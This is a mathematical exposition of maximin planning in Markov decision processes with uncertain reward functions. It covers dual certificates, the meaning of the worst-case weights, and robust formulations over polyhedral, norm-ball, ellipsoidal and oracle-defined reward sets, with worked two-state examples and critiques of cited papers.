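The left inequality means that the planner cannot raise the return by changing policy while the weights stay at $w^*$. The right inequality means that the adversary cannot lower the return by changing the weights while the policy stays the same.

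More detail follows from the derivation of the dual, which showed that $t^* \le \sum_k w^*_k V_k(x^*) \le \sum_s p_0(s)v(s)$. At the optimum the two ends are equal, so both differences are zero:

$$\sum_k w^*_k\big(V_k(x^*) - t^*\big) = 0, \qquad \sum_{s,a} x^*(s,a)\Big[v(s) - r_{w^*}(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big] = 0.$$

No term in either sum is negative, so every term is zero. This property is called complementary slackness. The first sum implies that any candidate whose return is above $t^*$ has weight zero, so only candidates that tie for the lowest return can have positive weight. The second sum implies that the agent takes only actions whose bracket is zero, and these are optimal actions for the mixture reward. Every maximin policy is therefore optimal for $r_{w^*}$.

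When $r_2$ is 3 in both states, the maximin policy "always $a$" has returns $(2,6)$, and $r_1$ gets all the weight. A reward function can also tie for the lowest return and still have zero weight. Suppose we add a third candidate, $r_3 = 0.6r_1 + 0.4r_2$, to the two-state example. Its return is 1.2 under every policy, so it ties with the other two at the optimum, but the original weights, with zero for $r_3$, are still optimal.

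### Certifying a solution

For any feasible $x$ and any weights $w$, whether or not they are optimal,

$$\min_k \sum_{s,a} r_k(s,a)\,x(s,a) \;\le\; t^* \;\le\; L(w).$$

The left side is what the policy guarantees, so the gap between the two sides bounds how much better any other policy could do. Anyone can check this certificate by evaluating one policy and solving one ordinary MDP, without trusting the software that produced $x$ and $w$.

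Suppose an iterative method stops after two rounds on the two-state example. In the first round it used the weights $(1,0)$ and found "always $a$". In the second it used $(0.5, 0.5)$ and found "always $b$". The average of the two occupancy measures has returns $(1, 1.5)$, so it guarantees a return of 1. The average weights are $(0.75, 0.25)$, and the best return under them is 1.5. The maximin value therefore lies between 1 and 1.5, so the averaged policy is at most 0.5 short of it, and the true shortfall is 0.2.

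The upper bound has to use the best policy for the mixture. The averaged policy earns $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1.5 = 1.125$ under the average weights, which is below the true maximin value of 1.2 and so is not an upper bound. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, study this kind of averaging for any convex function of the occupancy measure. Their main theorem optimises over policies, as the certificate requires. However, in a passage on non-convex functions, they also offer the payoff at the averaged pair as a bound, which would be a lower bound on the optimum in their cost-minimising notation. The two-round example shows that this bound can fail.

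Rounding also affects the certificate, because the solver's $v$ may violate some dual constraints. If the violations are at most $\delta$, adding $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ to every $v(s)$ satisfies all the constraints and raises the bound by the same amount. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$, the increase is $10^{-5}$. The same correction turns the approximately optimal output of value iteration into a valid upper bound on $L(w)$.

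The signs of the dual variables vary between solvers. SciPy's `linprog` returns the rate at which its minimized objective, $-t$, changes as the right-hand side of each constraint increases, so with the inequalities written as $t - \sum r_k x \le 0$, the weights come out negated. After flipping the signs, the weights should be non-negative and add up to 1. If they don't, the code is probably reading the wrong variables or the solver did not finish.

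In states that the maximin policy never visits, the solver may leave $v(s)$ higher than the best return available from that state, because the dual minimises $v$ only through the starting distribution. This does not weaken the bound, but using $v$ to choose actions in those states can lead to poor actions.

### Why optimising the mixture reward is not enough

The maximin policy is optimal for $r_{w^*}$, but other policies can be too, so an ordinary MDP solver given only $r_{w^*}$ may not return the maximin policy. In the two-state example, the mixture reward is 0.6 for each step on which the agent takes $a$ in $s_0$, and 1.2 for each step in $s_1$. "Always $a$" makes 2 discounted visits to its state-action pair and "always $b$" makes 1 discounted visit to $s_1$, so both have a return of 1.2, as does every other policy. The solver will normally return one of the two deterministic policies,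 whose worst-case return is 0.

Adjusting the weights cannot make the maximin policy the only optimal one. With $(0.61, 0.39)$ the only optimal policy is "always $a$", and with $(0.59, 0.41)$ it is "always $b$". The worst-case weights make the planner indifferent between $a$ and $b$, while the planner's own probabilities make the adversary indifferent between $r_1$ and $r_2$, so neither determines the other.

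Park and colleagues show the same failure in their one-state example, where the actions give rewards $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,1)$. The worst-case weights are equal, and under them the first two actions tie at 1.5 per step. The dual therefore gives the right value but does not determine the policy.

Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014) make this mistake in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*. They consider an agent that is unsure which of several MDPs it faces, and suggest as one potential solution finding the worst prior and then the policy that is optimal for it. Kleine Buening and colleagues (2023), who include Dimitrakakis, note that a deterministic policy that is optimal for a fixed prior is only a best response to that prior and does not solve the maximin problem.

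The shortcut works when only one occupancy measure is optimal for $r_{w^*}$, because the maximin policy's occupancy measure is always optimal for $r_{w^*}$. It is unreliable when every maximin policy randomises, because $r_{w^*}$, like any single reward function, also has a deterministic optimal policy. On the graph, a kink in $L$, such as the bottom of the V, is a point where several policies are optimal but have different returns under the individual reward functions.

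The simplest remedy is to take the policy from $x$, which the solver returns along with the weights. If only $w^*$ and $v$ are available, the planner can solve a smaller feasibility problem. This problem allows only actions whose dual constraints hold with equality, and requires a return of exactly $t^*$ for candidates with positive weight and at least $t^*$ for the others. Any $x$ that meets these conditions and the flow constraints is optimal. In the two-state example, the dual constraints hold with equality for all actions, and the equations $x = 1.2$ and $3 - 1.5x = 1.2$ determine the maximin policy.

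Park and colleagues remove the ties instead. At each step they add a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choice. For given weights, exactly one policy is then optimal, and it can be computed directly from the weights and values. In their one-state example it takes each of the first two actions with probability

$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{-1/(2\alpha)}}.$$

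At $\alpha = 0.1$ this is about 0.498, and the policy guarantees 1.498 per step instead of 1.5. The bonus changes the problem slightly, so the policy is only close to maximin, and it gets closer as $\alpha$ shrinks.

### What a single reward function can express

Zahavy and colleagues prove that, for some MDPs and some convex objectives, no reward function that depends only on the state and action, whether or not it is a mixture of the candidates, has exactly the same optimal policies as the objective. The reason is again that every such reward function has a deterministic optimal policy. Their example is an objective that rewards spreading visits as evenly as possible, but the argument also covers the two-state example.

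In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) want one reward function to rank all policies, not just the best, in the same order as the original objective. They argue that an algorithm rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward function must also correctly rank the policies the algorithm does find. They prove that if any single reward function reproduces the order, some weighted sum of the candidate reward functions does too.

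The two-state example shows why maximin usually fails this test. Its policies differ only in $x = x(s_0,a)$, and the return under any single reward function is linear in $x$, so it either increases with $x$, decreases with $x$, or is constant. The worst-case return rises until $x = 1.2$ and then falls, so no single reward function ranks the policies in the same order.

Skalse and Abate conclude that a single reward function can express the maximin order only if one candidate has the lowest return under every policy. But it can also do so when all candidates rank the policies the same way, although this condition is too restrictive to matter much in practice. For example, if $V_2 = 0.5V_1 + 0.3$, the lower return switches from $V_1$ to $V_2$ when $V_1$ passes 0.6, but the minimum always increases with $V_1$, so $r_1$ alone gives the right order.

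For expected returns, a stationary policy always suffices, as the correspondence with occupancy measures shows. Their informal explanation therefore also needs correcting where they suggest that a maximin policy may have to be non-stationary because the best choice can depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. That reasoning is correct if the planner cares about the minimum of the totals in each run. Here the obstacle is that the worst-case return is not linear in $x$.

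The difficulty remains even when the maximin policy is deterministic. Skalse and Abate show that every stationary deterministic policy is optimal for some reward function. In the version of the example with the third action $c$, if $c$ pays 0.7 per step under both candidates, "always $c$" guarantees 1.4 and is the only optimal policy under the weights $(0.6, 0.4)$. Under the same weights, "always $a$" and an even draw between "always $a$" and "always $b$" both score 1.2, although their worst cases are 0 and 1 respectively. An algorithm that stops before reaching the optimum could return either of these two policies.

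### What the weights mean

The weights add up to 1, so they can be read as a probability distribution over the candidate rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that such a distribution can represent either the planner's own belief about which case is likely or the choice of an adversary, whom they call nature. The worst-case mixture is the adversary's choice, which Abraham Wald called a least favourable distribution. The planner computes it from the transition probabilities and the candidate rewards, with no evidence about which candidate is right, so a weight of 0.6 on $r_1$ does not mean that $r_1$ has a 60% chance of being right.

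The weights depend on how much the agent can earn, and so on the environment. In the two-state example with a general discount factor, "always $a$" is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ under $r_1$ and "always $b$" is worth $3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ under $r_2$. Setting the weighted values equal gives $w_1 = 3\gamma/(1+3\gamma)$:

| Discount factor | Weight on $r_1$ | Weight on $r_2$ | Maximin value |
|---|---|---|---|
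| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 7.30 |

The reward functions are the same in every row. When $\gamma$ is small, the one-step delay before $r_2$ gives any reward greatly reduces its discounted return, so $r_2$ is harder to satisfy and has most of the weight. As $\gamma$ grows, the delay matters less and the weight shifts to $r_1$.

The weights also do not measure the importance of each reward function. Doubling $r_1$ increases its influence in any sum with fixed weights but lowers its worst-case weight from 0.6 to 3/7, or about 0.43. High returns under $r_1$ are now easier to reach, so the adversary puts less weight on it.

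Equal weights, the usual choice without information, are not generally the least favourable. Kleine Buening and colleagues computed exact or approximate worst-case priors for agents that learn about an unknown MDP as they act. The worst-case prior varied with the setting, and the corresponding policies were more robust than policies that assumed a uniform prior. Their agents faced uncertain transitions, so the size of this advantage does not carry over to candidate rewards.

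The mixture is useful for putting a value on information. Both papers on worst-case priors give the bound

$$L(w) \le \sum_k w_k \max_\pi V_k(\pi),$$

where the right side is the expected return of a planner who learns the right candidate before choosing a policy. At the worst-case mixture in the two-state example, it is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 3 = 2.4$, twice the maximin value. If the candidates really were drawn with these probabilities, finding out which one applied would be worth 1.2. With other probabilities the figure would be different.

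### The weights as sensitivities

The weights also show how much the maximin value changes when the candidates change. Adding a constant $\delta$ to every return under candidate $k$ changes $L(w)$ to $L(w) + \delta w_k$ and, for small $\delta$, changes the maximin value by $\delta w^*_k$. In the two-state example, adding 0.05 to $r_1$ at every step adds 0.1 to $V_1$. The returns are then equal at $x = 1.16$, and the maximin value is 1.26, an increase of $0.6 \times 0.1$.

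Changing a single entry $r_k(s,a)$ by a small $\delta$ changes the maximin value by about $w^*_k\,x^*(s,a)\,\delta$ if $x^*$ and $w^*$ are unique. An error in one reward therefore matters most when the candidate has a large weight and the policy visits that pair often. Similarly, $v(s)$ gives the sensitivity of the maximin value to the probability of starting in $s$. If the agent starts in $s_1$ with probability 0.1 instead of 0, the maximin value rises by $0.1 \times (2.4 - 1.2) = 0.12$.

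A planner can use these figures to decide which candidates deserve more work. Ruling out a candidate with zero weight cannot raise the guarantee, because the remaining weights still give the same upper bound. But deleting a candidate that might still be correct can lead the solver to a worse policy. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions whose rewards under $(r_1, r_2)$ are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The maximin value is 1, and the weights $(1,0)$ give a matching upper bound. Without $r_2$, however, both actions guarantee 1, and the solver may choose the second, which gets zero reward if $r_2$ is correct.

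The worst-case weights are not always unique. With action $c$ paying 0.7, $L(w)$ is the largest of $2w_1$, $3w_2$ and 1.4, so its V-shaped graph has a flat bottom and every $w_1$ between about 0.53 and 0.70 is optimal. A simplex solver typically returns one end of this range, and an interior-point solver returns a point inside it. The difference matters if anyone then optimises the mixture reward, because "always $c$" is the only optimal policy inside the range but ties with "always $a$" at $w_1 = 0.7$. Optimising the mixture reward can therefore fail to recover the maximin policy even though that policy is deterministic.

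When the optimal weights are not unique, the maximin value responds differently to increases and decreases in returns. Raising all returns under $r_1$ by a small $\delta$ raises the maximin value by only $0.53\delta$, because the adversary can use the lowest optimal weight on $r_1$, which is 0.53. Lowering them by $\delta$ reduces the value by $0.70\delta$, since the highest optimal weight is 0.70. To find the range of optimal weights for candidate $k$, the planner can add the constraint $\sum_s p_0(s)v(s) \le t^*$ to the dual, with a small allowance for rounding, and then minimise and maximise $w_k$. This takes two extra linear programs per candidate.

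## Handling polyhedral and other convex sets of rewards

Planners cannot always list every candidate reward function. They may know only that each reward lies between two limits, or that the right reward function is close to a given one, and infinitely many reward functions fit either description. The maximin program has one inequality per candidate, so it cannot handle such a set directly. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, a few extra variables or a closed formula can usually replace the infinitely many inequalities.

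### A set and its convex hull

The convex hull of $r_1,\dots,r_K$ is the set of all weighted averages $\sum_k w_k r_k$. A policy's return under such an average is the same average of its returns $V_1,\dots,V_K$, so it is never below the smallest of them. Every policy therefore has the same worst case over the hull as over the list, and the two sets have the same maximin policies. (This relies on the agent not seeing its rewards during the run.)

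When the set of rewards is a polytope with a few known corners, the planner can use the same method with the corners as the candidates. In the two-state example, $r_1$ and $r_2$ already cover every reward function $w r_1 + (1-w) r_2$ with $w$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose the planner can narrow $w$ down to the range from 0.3 to 0.7. The corners are now the reward functions at the two ends of the range. Writing $x$ for $x(s_0,a)$ as before, with $V_1 = x$ and $V_2 = 3 - 1.5x$, their returns are

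$$2.1 - 0.75x \quad (w = 0.3), \qquad 0.9 + 0.25x \quad (w = 0.7).$$

Both equal 1.2 at $x = 1.2$, so neither the policy nor the value has changed. The worst-case mixture, $w = 0.6$, is still in the set, and no policy earns more than 1.2 under it.

A range of 0.3 to 0.5 does not include the worst-case mixture. The return at the upper end is $1.5 - 0.25x$, so the returns at both ends now fall as $x$ rises. "Always $b$" becomes optimal, and the value rises to 1.5.

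| Range of $w$ | Maximin policy | Maximin value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | $a$ with probability 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Any with $x \le 1.2$ | 1.20 |
| 0.3 to 0.59 | Always $b$ | 1.23 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Always $b$ | 1.50 |

The value changes gradually as the upper limit falls, but the policy changes abruptly when the limit passes 0.6. A planner whose limit is near such a point should check it carefully, since "always $b$" earns nothing if $r_1$ is the correct reward.

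### Sets given by inequalities

Many reward sets are given by linear inequalities, $\{r : Ar \le b\}$, where $A$ is now a matrix with one column per state-action pair, not the set of actions. Listing the corners of such a set can be infeasible. If each of 10,000 rewards lies between two limits, the set has 20,000 inequalities but $2^{10{,}000}$ corners, or about $10^{3010}$.

Linear programming duality avoids the corners. For a fixed $x$, the adversary minimises $r\cdot x = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$ subject to $Ar \le b$. Take any vector $y \ge 0$, with one entry per inequality, such that $A^\top y = -x$. Then every $r$ in the set satisfies

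$$r\cdot x = -(A^\top y)\cdot r = -y\cdot(Ar) \ge -b\cdot y.$$

Each such $y$ gives a lower bound on the worst-case return. By duality, the best of these bounds equals the worst-case return whenever that is finite. The adversary's minimisation has become a maximisation over $y$, and the planner is already maximising over $x$, so the two merge into a single linear program:

$$\text{maximise}\quad -b\cdot y \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad A^\top y + x = 0, \quad y \ge 0 \ \text{ and the flow constraints}.$$

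Grand-Clément recommends this step for polytopes of rewards. It is standard in robust optimisation, which studies problems whose data are known only to lie in some set. *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection* (2020) gives the same dual for investment problems and notes that the resulting program grows only polynomially with the size of the original problem and the dimensions of the set.

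The program is smaller if the rewards are combinations $\sum_k w_k f_k$ of a few known features and the inequalities restrict the weights, $Aw \le b$. The vector of returns under the features then replaces $x$ in the first constraint, so that constraint has one equation per feature instead of one per state-action pair.

In the two-state example, the inequalities are $-w \le -0.3$ and $w \le u$, and the return is $V_2 + w(V_1 - V_2)$. The planner maximises

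$$V_2 + 0.3\,y_1 - u\,y_2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad y_1 - y_2 = V_1 - V_2,$$

together with the flow constraints. With $u = 0.5$ the solution is "always $b$", with $y_1 = 0$ and $y_2 = 3$, and the objective is $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$. The entries of $y$ are also sensitivities. Here, raising the upper limit by 0.01 lowers the guarantee by 0.03.

The solver returns the worst-case reward function as the dual variables of $A^\top y + x = 0$, up to sign. To see why, take the dual program from the previous section and let the reward function itself be a variable:

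$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_s p_0(s)\,v(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s'), \quad Ar \le b.$$

This is the dual of the merged program, so the same certificate applies. For any $r$ in the set, the best return under $r$ is an upper bound on the maximin value.

### When the minimum is unbounded

If the inequalities set no lower limit on some reward, a policy that collects this reward has no finite worst case. No $y$ then satisfies $A^\top y = -x$, so the merged program excludes the policy.

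For example, suppose that in $s_0$ action $a$ gives a reward between 1 and 2 and action $b$ gives 0, while the reward in $s_1$ is at most 3 per step, with no lower limit. The upper limit is the only inequality that involves $s_1$, so the column for $s_1$ in the constraint is $y + x(s_1) = 0$. Both terms are nonnegative, so both must be zero. The program returns the policy "always $a$", with a guarantee of 2.

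The merged program is infeasible when no policy has a finite worst case. If no $r$ satisfies $Ar \le b$, the program can be either unbounded or infeasible. Running a small linear program first to check that these inequalities have a solution is worthwhile, since otherwise infeasibility could have either cause.

### Intervals for each state-action pair

When each reward can vary independently within its own interval, the merged program is unnecessary. As before, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP with every reward set to its lower bound, so a deterministic policy suffices.

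Letting each reward vary independently makes the guarantee pessimistic. Let $r_0 = r_1 + r_2$ in the two-state example, so that taking $a$ in $s_0$ gives a reward of 1 and each step in $s_1$ gives a reward of 3. If each of these rewards could independently fall to zero, every policy would have a guarantee of zero.

The same pessimism arises when planners apply robust value iteration, the usual algorithm for robust MDPs, to rewards that vary together across states. The algorithm takes the worst case separately in each state. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, prove that it solves the problem for the smallest set that contains the original and lets each state's rewards vary independently. With the candidates $r_1$ and $r_2$, this larger set lets the adversary switch candidates between states, so robust value iteration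 returns 0 instead of 1.2.

A limit on the total deviation reduces the pessimism. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, describe a set in which each quantity can fall part of the way to its lower limit, but the fractions can add up to no more than a budget $\Gamma$. If $d(s,a)$ is the largest possible fall in each reward, the planner maximises

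$$r_0\cdot x - \Gamma z - \sum_{s,a} q(s,a) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad z + q(s,a) \ge d(s,a)\,x(s,a), \quad z, q \ge 0,$$

and the flow constraints. For whole numbers $\Gamma$, the subtracted terms equal the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest values of $d(s,a)\,x(s,a)$.

In the example with $r_0 = r_1 + r_2$, a budget of 1 lets the adversary cancel one of the two payments completely. This leaves the smaller of $V_1$ and $V_2$, so the problem is the same as the original maximin problem, with value 1.2. A budget of 2 gives the interval case, with value 0. A budget of 1/2 gives the same policy as a budget of 1, but the value is 1.8.

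### Norm balls

Another common description is a reference reward function $r_0$ and a maximum distance $\epsilon$ from it. The set contains every $r$ with $\|r - r_0\|_p \le \epsilon$, where

$$\|z\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |z_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

and $\|z\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry. Write $r = r_0 - d$. Hölder's inequality states that $d\cdot x \le \|d\|_p\,\|x\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and some $d$ of every length attains equality. The worst-case return is therefore

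$$r_0\cdot x - \epsilon\,\|x\|_q.$$

Gadot and colleagues derive this formula and the reward function that attains it. For finite $q$, the adversary reduces the reward of each pair by

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{x(s,a)}{\|x\|_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

For $p = 2$, the adversary reduces each pair's reward in proportion to its number of visits. For $p = 1$, it concentrates the whole reduction on the most visited pairs. In both cases the penalty is larger for a policy that makes most of its visits to a few pairs, so the maximin policy tends to spread its visits. For $p = \infty$, the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the total number of visits, which is $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, so the planner can optimise $r_0$ alone.

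The table shows the results for $\epsilon = 2$ and $r_0 = r_1 + r_2$ in the two-state example, counting $s_1$ as having a single action:

| $p$ | Adversary's limit | Penalty | Probability of $a$ | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\infty$ | 2 off every reward | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Squared reductions add up to 4 | $2\,\lVert x\rVert_2$ | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 1 | Reductions add up to 2 | $2\max x(s,a)$ | 0.50 | 1.33 |

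The penalty for $p = 1$ or $p = 2$ depends on how the planner lists the actions. If $s_1$ had two identical actions, the agent could lower the penalty by dividing its visits between them, because their rewards are separate unknowns in the set. The planner should merge duplicate actions before using such a set.

It is also unsafe to compute the worst-case reward function for the current policy and then optimise the policy against it. For $p = 1$, the maximin policy visits all three pairs equally often, $2/3$ times each, and the formula of Gadot and colleagues subtracts $2/3$ from each reward. Under the resulting reward function, "always $b$" earns $5/3$ and the maximin policy earns $4/3$, so an optimiser would switch to "always $b$", even though its worst-case return is only 1. The saddle point has a different worst-case reward function, which subtracts $1/3$ from the reward for action $a$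 and a total of $5/3$ from the rewards for the other two pairs. All policies have the same return under this function, as they do under the worst-case mixture of $r_1$ and $r_2$. Solving for $x$ directly avoids the problem.

Norms are convex, so the planner maximises a concave function under linear constraints. For $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, this is a linear program. For other values of $p$, *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) notes that constraints on $\|x\|_q$ reduce to second-order cone constraints when $q$ is rational. A second-order cone constraint requires the Euclidean length of a linear expression to be at most another linear expression. Many solvers accept such constraints directly.

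### Ellipsoids and other convex sets

In a norm ball, errors are equally large in all directions. An ellipsoid allows some errors to be larger than others, or to occur together. Write the set as $\{r_0 + Bu : \|u\|_2 \le 1\}$, where each column of the matrix $B$ is one pattern of errors. The adversary minimises $u\cdot(B^\top x)$ by pointing $u$ in the opposite direction to $B^\top x$, which gives the program

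$$\text{maximise}\quad r_0\cdot x - z \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|B^\top x\|_2 \le z \ \text{ and the flow constraints}.$$

If the planner has estimated $r_0$ from data and the errors have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a natural choice of $B$ satisfies $BB^\top = \kappa^2\Sigma$. The penalty is then $\kappa\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x}$, which is $\kappa$ times the standard deviation of the error in the policy's estimated return.

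The benefit of randomising depends on how the errors in the estimated rewards are correlated. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, each with an estimated reward of 1 and an error with standard deviation 1. If the errors are independent, choosing each action with probability 1/2 lowers the penalty from $\kappa$ to about $0.71\kappa$. Randomising this way does not help if the errors are always equal, and it removes the penalty if they are always opposite.

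A second-order cone program is harder to solve exactly than a linear program because its solution may contain square roots even when all the data are whole numbers. *On the Complexity of p-Order Cone Programs* (2025) gives a method that decides exactly whether a linear program with $m$ ellipsoidally uncertain constraints and $n$ unknowns has a solution, but it takes $(mn)^{O(mn)}$ arithmetic operations, which is far too many for a large MDP. Numerical solvers avoid needing so many operations by stopping at a chosen tolerance.

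The shape of the set affects how conservative the solution is and how sensitive it is to changes in the data, as well as computing time. Bertsimas and colleagues chose portfolios of ten assets from 300 monthly returns, using an ellipsoid, a budgeted set and a set built from averages of the historical returns. They solved 600 of these robust programs in just under ten minutes, whereas eight versions of an exact probabilistic model took about 5.2 hours. The budgeted set gave rather conservative portfolios on the original data, but its results hardly changed when they altered each return at random by up to 2%. The results from the other two sets changed substantially. This was a single random trial on a one-step problem, so the ranking may be different for MDPs.

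For other convex sets, the planner can often still replace the inner minimum by its dual. Grand-Clément notes that this gives a convex program when finitely many convex constraints describe the set and the inner problem and its dual have the same value. A common condition that guarantees equal values is that some reward function in the set satisfies all the non-linear constraints strictly. If the values differ, every dual solution still gives a valid guarantee, but the best such guarantee may be lower than the true worst case.

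### Sets known only through an oracle

Some sets are defined by too many inequalities to write down, but it is still easy to test whether a given reward function belongs to them. A separation oracle is a routine that takes a reward function and either confirms that it is in the set or returns a linear inequality that every member of the set satisfies and the given function violates.

Huang and colleagues use an oracle for the set of reward functions under which an observed expert is within a tolerance $\eta$ of optimal. This set is defined by one inequality for every policy that might beat the expert. To test a reward function, the oracle solves the ordinary MDP for it. If the best policy beats the expert by more than $\eta$, the oracle returns the inequality "this policy beats the expert by at most $\eta$". With several experts, possibly from different environments, a reward function must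 pass this test for each expert.

Suppose the expert in the two-state example always takes $b$, the tolerance is 0.5, and the candidates are $w r_1 + (1-w) r_2$ with $w$ between 0 and 1. At $w = 1$, the oracle finds that "always $a$" earns 2 and the expert earns 0. It returns the inequality $2w - 3(1-w) \le 0.5$, or $w \le 0.7$. This single inequality describes the whole set. Over this set, the expert's policy guarantees only 0.9, whereas taking $a$ with probability 0.75 guarantees 1.2.

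A cutting-plane method uses an oracle to build up the description as it goes. It keeps a short list of candidates and repeats these steps:

1. Solve the maximin program for the listed candidates, which gives $x$ and $t$.
2. Find the reward function in the full set with the lowest return for this $x$.
3. If that return is at least $t$, up to a tolerance, stop. Otherwise, add the reward function to the list.

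Step 2 can itself use cutting planes. The planner minimises $r\cdot x$ over a simple set that contains the true one and checks the minimiser with the oracle. If the oracle rejects it, the planner adds the inequality the oracle returns and minimises again. After each round of the outer method, the maximin value is at least the return from step 2, and at most $t$ because the list contains only some of the candidate rewards. If the true set is a polytope and step 2 always returns a corner, the outer method stops after finitely many rounds.

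In the worst case, the number of rounds can be very large. The ellipsoid method has a better theoretical bound, with a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of bits in the data. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solutions and tests its centre. If the oracle returns a violated inequality, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid where every point violates it and encloses the rest in an ellipsoid of smaller volume.

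### Learning from an expert

Huang and colleagues use the ellipsoid method to prove that a maximin policy can be computed exactly in polynomial time, given a polynomial-time oracle for the rewards and a polynomial-time exact MDP solver. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of $k$ known features, and they search over vectors of expected feature totals instead of occupancy measures. They check whether a policy can achieve a given vector by calling the MDP solver with different weights. From the policies the solver returns, they build a mixed policy that achieves the optimal vector. When the transition probabilities are listed explicitly, the flow constraints describe the achievable vectors directly, and only the rewards need an oracle.

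The ellipsoid method is slow in practice, so the researchers also give an iterative algorithm called follow the perturbed leader. In each round, the agent finds the best policy for the sum of all previous weight vectors plus random noise, and the adversary finds the worst weights for the sum of all previous feature totals plus noise. After $T$ rounds the agent draws one of its $T$ policies at random. With probability at least $1 - 2\xi$, this mixed policy falls short of the maximin value by at most

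$$\frac{k^2\big(6 + 4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\big)}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

On a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features, the algorithm appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 3,324 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. For that run, the theorem's error bound is about 448 at 90% confidence, which is uninformative because no return can exceed 25 under the theorem's assumptions. Getting the bound below 1 would take about 65 million rounds. The evidence of convergence is therefore empirical, and the two-sided bounds from the previous section are a better check. The experiments also used a cutting-plane method instead of the ellipsoid method to find the worst weights.

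In the main gridworld test, the expert moved through a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain. The agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid that also contained a fifth type. Over 100 runs, the maximin policy never entered the unfamiliar terrain, but a baseline that guessed its reward at random sometimes did. When 10% of moves went in a random direction, the maximin policy entered it occasionally, but much less often than the baseline.

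This result follows from how the set was defined. No policy in the smaller grid visits the fifth terrain, so none of the expert's inequalities involves its weight, and the adversary can set that weight to its lower limit. A planner who simply assigned that limit to unknown terrain would probably avoid it too. A second test, with a cart that balances a pole, shows how demonstrations can reduce this caution. With an expert who had encountered only a blue block, the cart avoided both the blue block and an unfamiliar yellow one. With a second expert who had moved safely past the yellow block, the cart went further towards that block.

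Huang and colleagues allow every weight between −1 and 1, so the reward function that is zero everywhere always passes the expert's test, and the maximin value can never be positive. In the two-state example, with separate weights between −1 and 1 on $r_1$ and $r_2$, the set also contains $-r_1 - \tfrac56 r_2$. Under this reward function, "always $b$" earns −2.5 and "always $a$" earns −2, so the difference is within the tolerance of 0.5. The maximin policy over this set is "always $a$", the opposite of what the expert does. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1 prevents this in this example.

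### Rewards correlated with a proxy

Liu and colleagues start from a proxy reward and a reference policy. Their candidates are all reward functions that have a fixed mean $M$, a fixed standard deviation $V$ and a fixed correlation $\rho$ with the proxy, measured over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. They normalise the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. With their scaling of returns by $1-\gamma$, the worst-case return of a policy is

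$$M + V\Big[\rho\,c - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - c^2}\Big],$$

where $c$ is the policy's return under the proxy. The term $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's visits differ from the reference policy's: if $\bar x$ and $\bar x_0$ are the two occupancy measures, scaled to add up to 1, then $\chi^2 = \sum \bar x^2/\bar x_0 - 1$.

A short calculation confirms the formula. Every candidate has the form $M + V(\rho\cdot\text{proxy} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,u)$, where $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. The ratio $\bar x/\bar x_0$ is the sum of the constant 1, $c$ times the proxy, and a remainder of size $\sqrt{\chi^2 - c^2}$ that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary controls only $u$, and the most harmful choice is a negative multiple of the remainder.

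Fixing the variance gives the surface of an ellipsoid without its interior, so the set is not convex. Its convex hull includes the interior and has the same worst cases. For a listed MDP, the remainder is linear in $\bar x$ plus a constant, so the problem is a second-order cone program with flow constraints. Liu and colleagues target larger problems and estimate the ratio $\bar x/\bar x_0$ with a classifier.

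The reference policy has $c = 0$ and $\chi^2 = 0$, so its worst case is $M$, and the maximin policy cannot do worse than the reference policy if the true reward function is in the set. But the criterion can be very cautious. Let the proxy in the two-state example be $r_1 + r_2$, and let the reference policy take $a$ with probability 0.75. "Always $b$" raises the average proxy reward per step from 1.2 to 1.5, but its worst case is better than the reference policy's only if $\rho$ exceeds $\sqrt{15/16}$, or about 0.97. At any lower correlation, the maximin policy is the reference policy.

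The formula applies only to policies that visit no pairs beyond those the reference policy visits. On other pairs, the correlation places no limit on the rewards, so the worst case is unbounded, and a linear or cone program would have to set visits to those pairs to zero. The trained policies did not always avoid them. The evaluation excluded the trajectories that reached such pairs and reported the share of visits separately, so the published worst-case returns leave out the most dangerous behaviour.

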